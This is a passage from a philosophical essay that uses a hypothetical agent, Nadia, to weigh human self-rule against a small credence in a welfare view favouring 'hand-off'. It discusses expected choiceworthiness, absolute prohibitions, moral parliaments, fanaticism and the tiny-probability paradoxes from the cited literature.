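Maximising expected choiceworthiness can also protect self-rule no matter how much welfare is lost. Suppose Nadia is 99% confident in the welfare view but gives 1% to a view that absolutely forbids giving up self-rule permanently. No finite number of good lives can represent an absolute prohibition. If she counts breaking it as an infinite loss, then a 1% chance of that loss is still infinitely bad in expectation, and she must refuse hand-off however much welfare it would bring. This would be true even if her credence in the prohibition were 10⁻²⁰. A view that gave self-rule lexical priority over welfare would have the same effect, much as strict priority lets tiny risks decide everything within a single theory.

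Even a prohibition with finite weight may dominate the decision at a very low credence. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine someone who gives a credence of one in a million to a rule against lying unless the lie would do as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. A rule against hand-off with the same credence and threshold would have an expected weight of 10⁹⁴ lives. This far exceeds the 10⁵⁶ good lives in the future with a hundred billion galaxies, each supporting 10⁴⁵.

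This is a problem for anyone who defends hand-off by citing a small credence in the welfare view. Their opponents can apply the same method to a small credence in a prohibition, and the prohibition will win. Defenders could reply that Nadia should have almost no credence in a theory with such inflated stakes. Greaves and Ord make a similar reply about "hysterical" theories, which are ordinary theories with every value multiplied by a million. But absolute constraints are a long-standing part of moral philosophy, and if the stakes are infinite, only a credence of exactly zero would stop the prohibition from winning. Nadia might also give some credence to an absolute prohibition on ruling digital minds without their consent. Keeping power and giving it up could then both carry a chance of infinite loss, and the method would not rank them.

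The parliament avoids this problem, because a theory with 1% of Nadia's credence gets one delegate whatever it forbids. Equalising variance also reduces the influence of extreme theories, but some other ways of rescaling do not, such as giving every theory the same distance between its best and worst options. In an example from MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, Sophie has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose best outcome is ten billion happy lives and whose worst is ten billion lives of agony, and 1% in a view that absolutely forbids lying. This scale makes a lie as wrong on the absolutist view as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is on the utilitarian one, so Sophie must not lie even to save her family from a murderer at the door.

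### Whether a 1% chance is small enough to ignore

Many people think it is a mistake to let a very unlikely possibility settle a decision because its stakes are so high. Philosophers call the opposing view fanaticism. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, defines it as the claim that a gamble with any chance of success, however tiny, is better than a guaranteed good of any finite size if the prize is large enough. In his main example, a donor with $2,000 can save one person from malaria or fund research that has a minuscule chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. Fanaticism implies that the donor should fund the research.

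Wilkinson defends fanaticism because rejecting it also has consequences that are hard to accept. A slightly lower chance of success seems always worth accepting if the prize grows enough. Repeating that trade often enough leads from a certain good to a tiny chance of an enormous one. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, illustrate the same reasoning with a story. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life, and the devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the chance by 0.999. Every swap looks reasonable, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living any longer.

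Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects must have one of three uncomfortable properties. It may be reckless, which is close to what Wilkinson calls fanatical. It may be timid, so that at some point no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a tiny drop in its probability. Or it may deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. They also argue that timidity can make the best choice depend on distant events that nobody can influence. Recklessness has strange results too, since a civilisation that was almost certain that infinite value was impossible would keep spending nearly everything on the search for it instead of building a utopia.

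Nadia can't avoid recklessness just by favouring a timid theory. Beckstead and Thomas prove that if she gives any credence to a reckless theory, and treats moral uncertainty in the same way as uncertainty about facts is standardly treated, her own preferences must be reckless too. The proof assumes that she prefers one option to another whenever it is at least as good on every theory she finds plausible and better on at least one. Her overall scale of value is then a weighted sum of the theories' scales, so if one theory's scale has no upper limit, the sum has none either.

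She could reject that method and ignore sufficiently small chances, but it is hard to argue that 1% is small enough. Wilkinson cites experiments in which people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss, or thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than a safe one. He considers both responses clearly foolish. Greaves and Ord note that people sensibly insure their homes when the chance of ever making a claim is well under 1%. They also think that anyone who knows the debates in population ethics should give the Total View and related critical-level views a combined credence of at least about 1%.

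The 1% must also be multiplied by the probability of the future in question. If a future with 10⁴⁵ lives has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, the probability that it occurs and the welfare view is correct is 10⁻²⁰. Someone who rejects fanaticism could take the welfare view seriously and still ignore that future. A less extreme future is harder to ignore. A 0.1% chance of 10²⁴ lives gives a combined probability of one in 100,000, and people wear seat belts to guard against smaller risks. In that case, hand-off is better if g exceeds about 10⁻⁷ of a good life, or about four minutes. Rejecting fanaticism therefore excludes the largest possible futures, but the remaining ones may still be large enough to outweigh self-rule.

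The size of Nadia's sacrifice also weakens the comparison with insurance. Greaves and Ord contrast their examples with someone who has a minute credence that setting cats on fire for fun is good. Acting on that credence would be absurd, both because it should be so low and because the act is repugnant. In their own examples, the Total View overrides only mild preferences, such as a reluctance to pay for settling space. Nadia's 1% credence is high enough to resemble insurance, but permanently giving up self-rule is much more than a mild sacrifice. People who insure a house pay a small part of what they own, while Nadia would give up everything that she is 99% sure matters in this choice. That loss is a reason to doubt the method even when the chance is too large to ignore.
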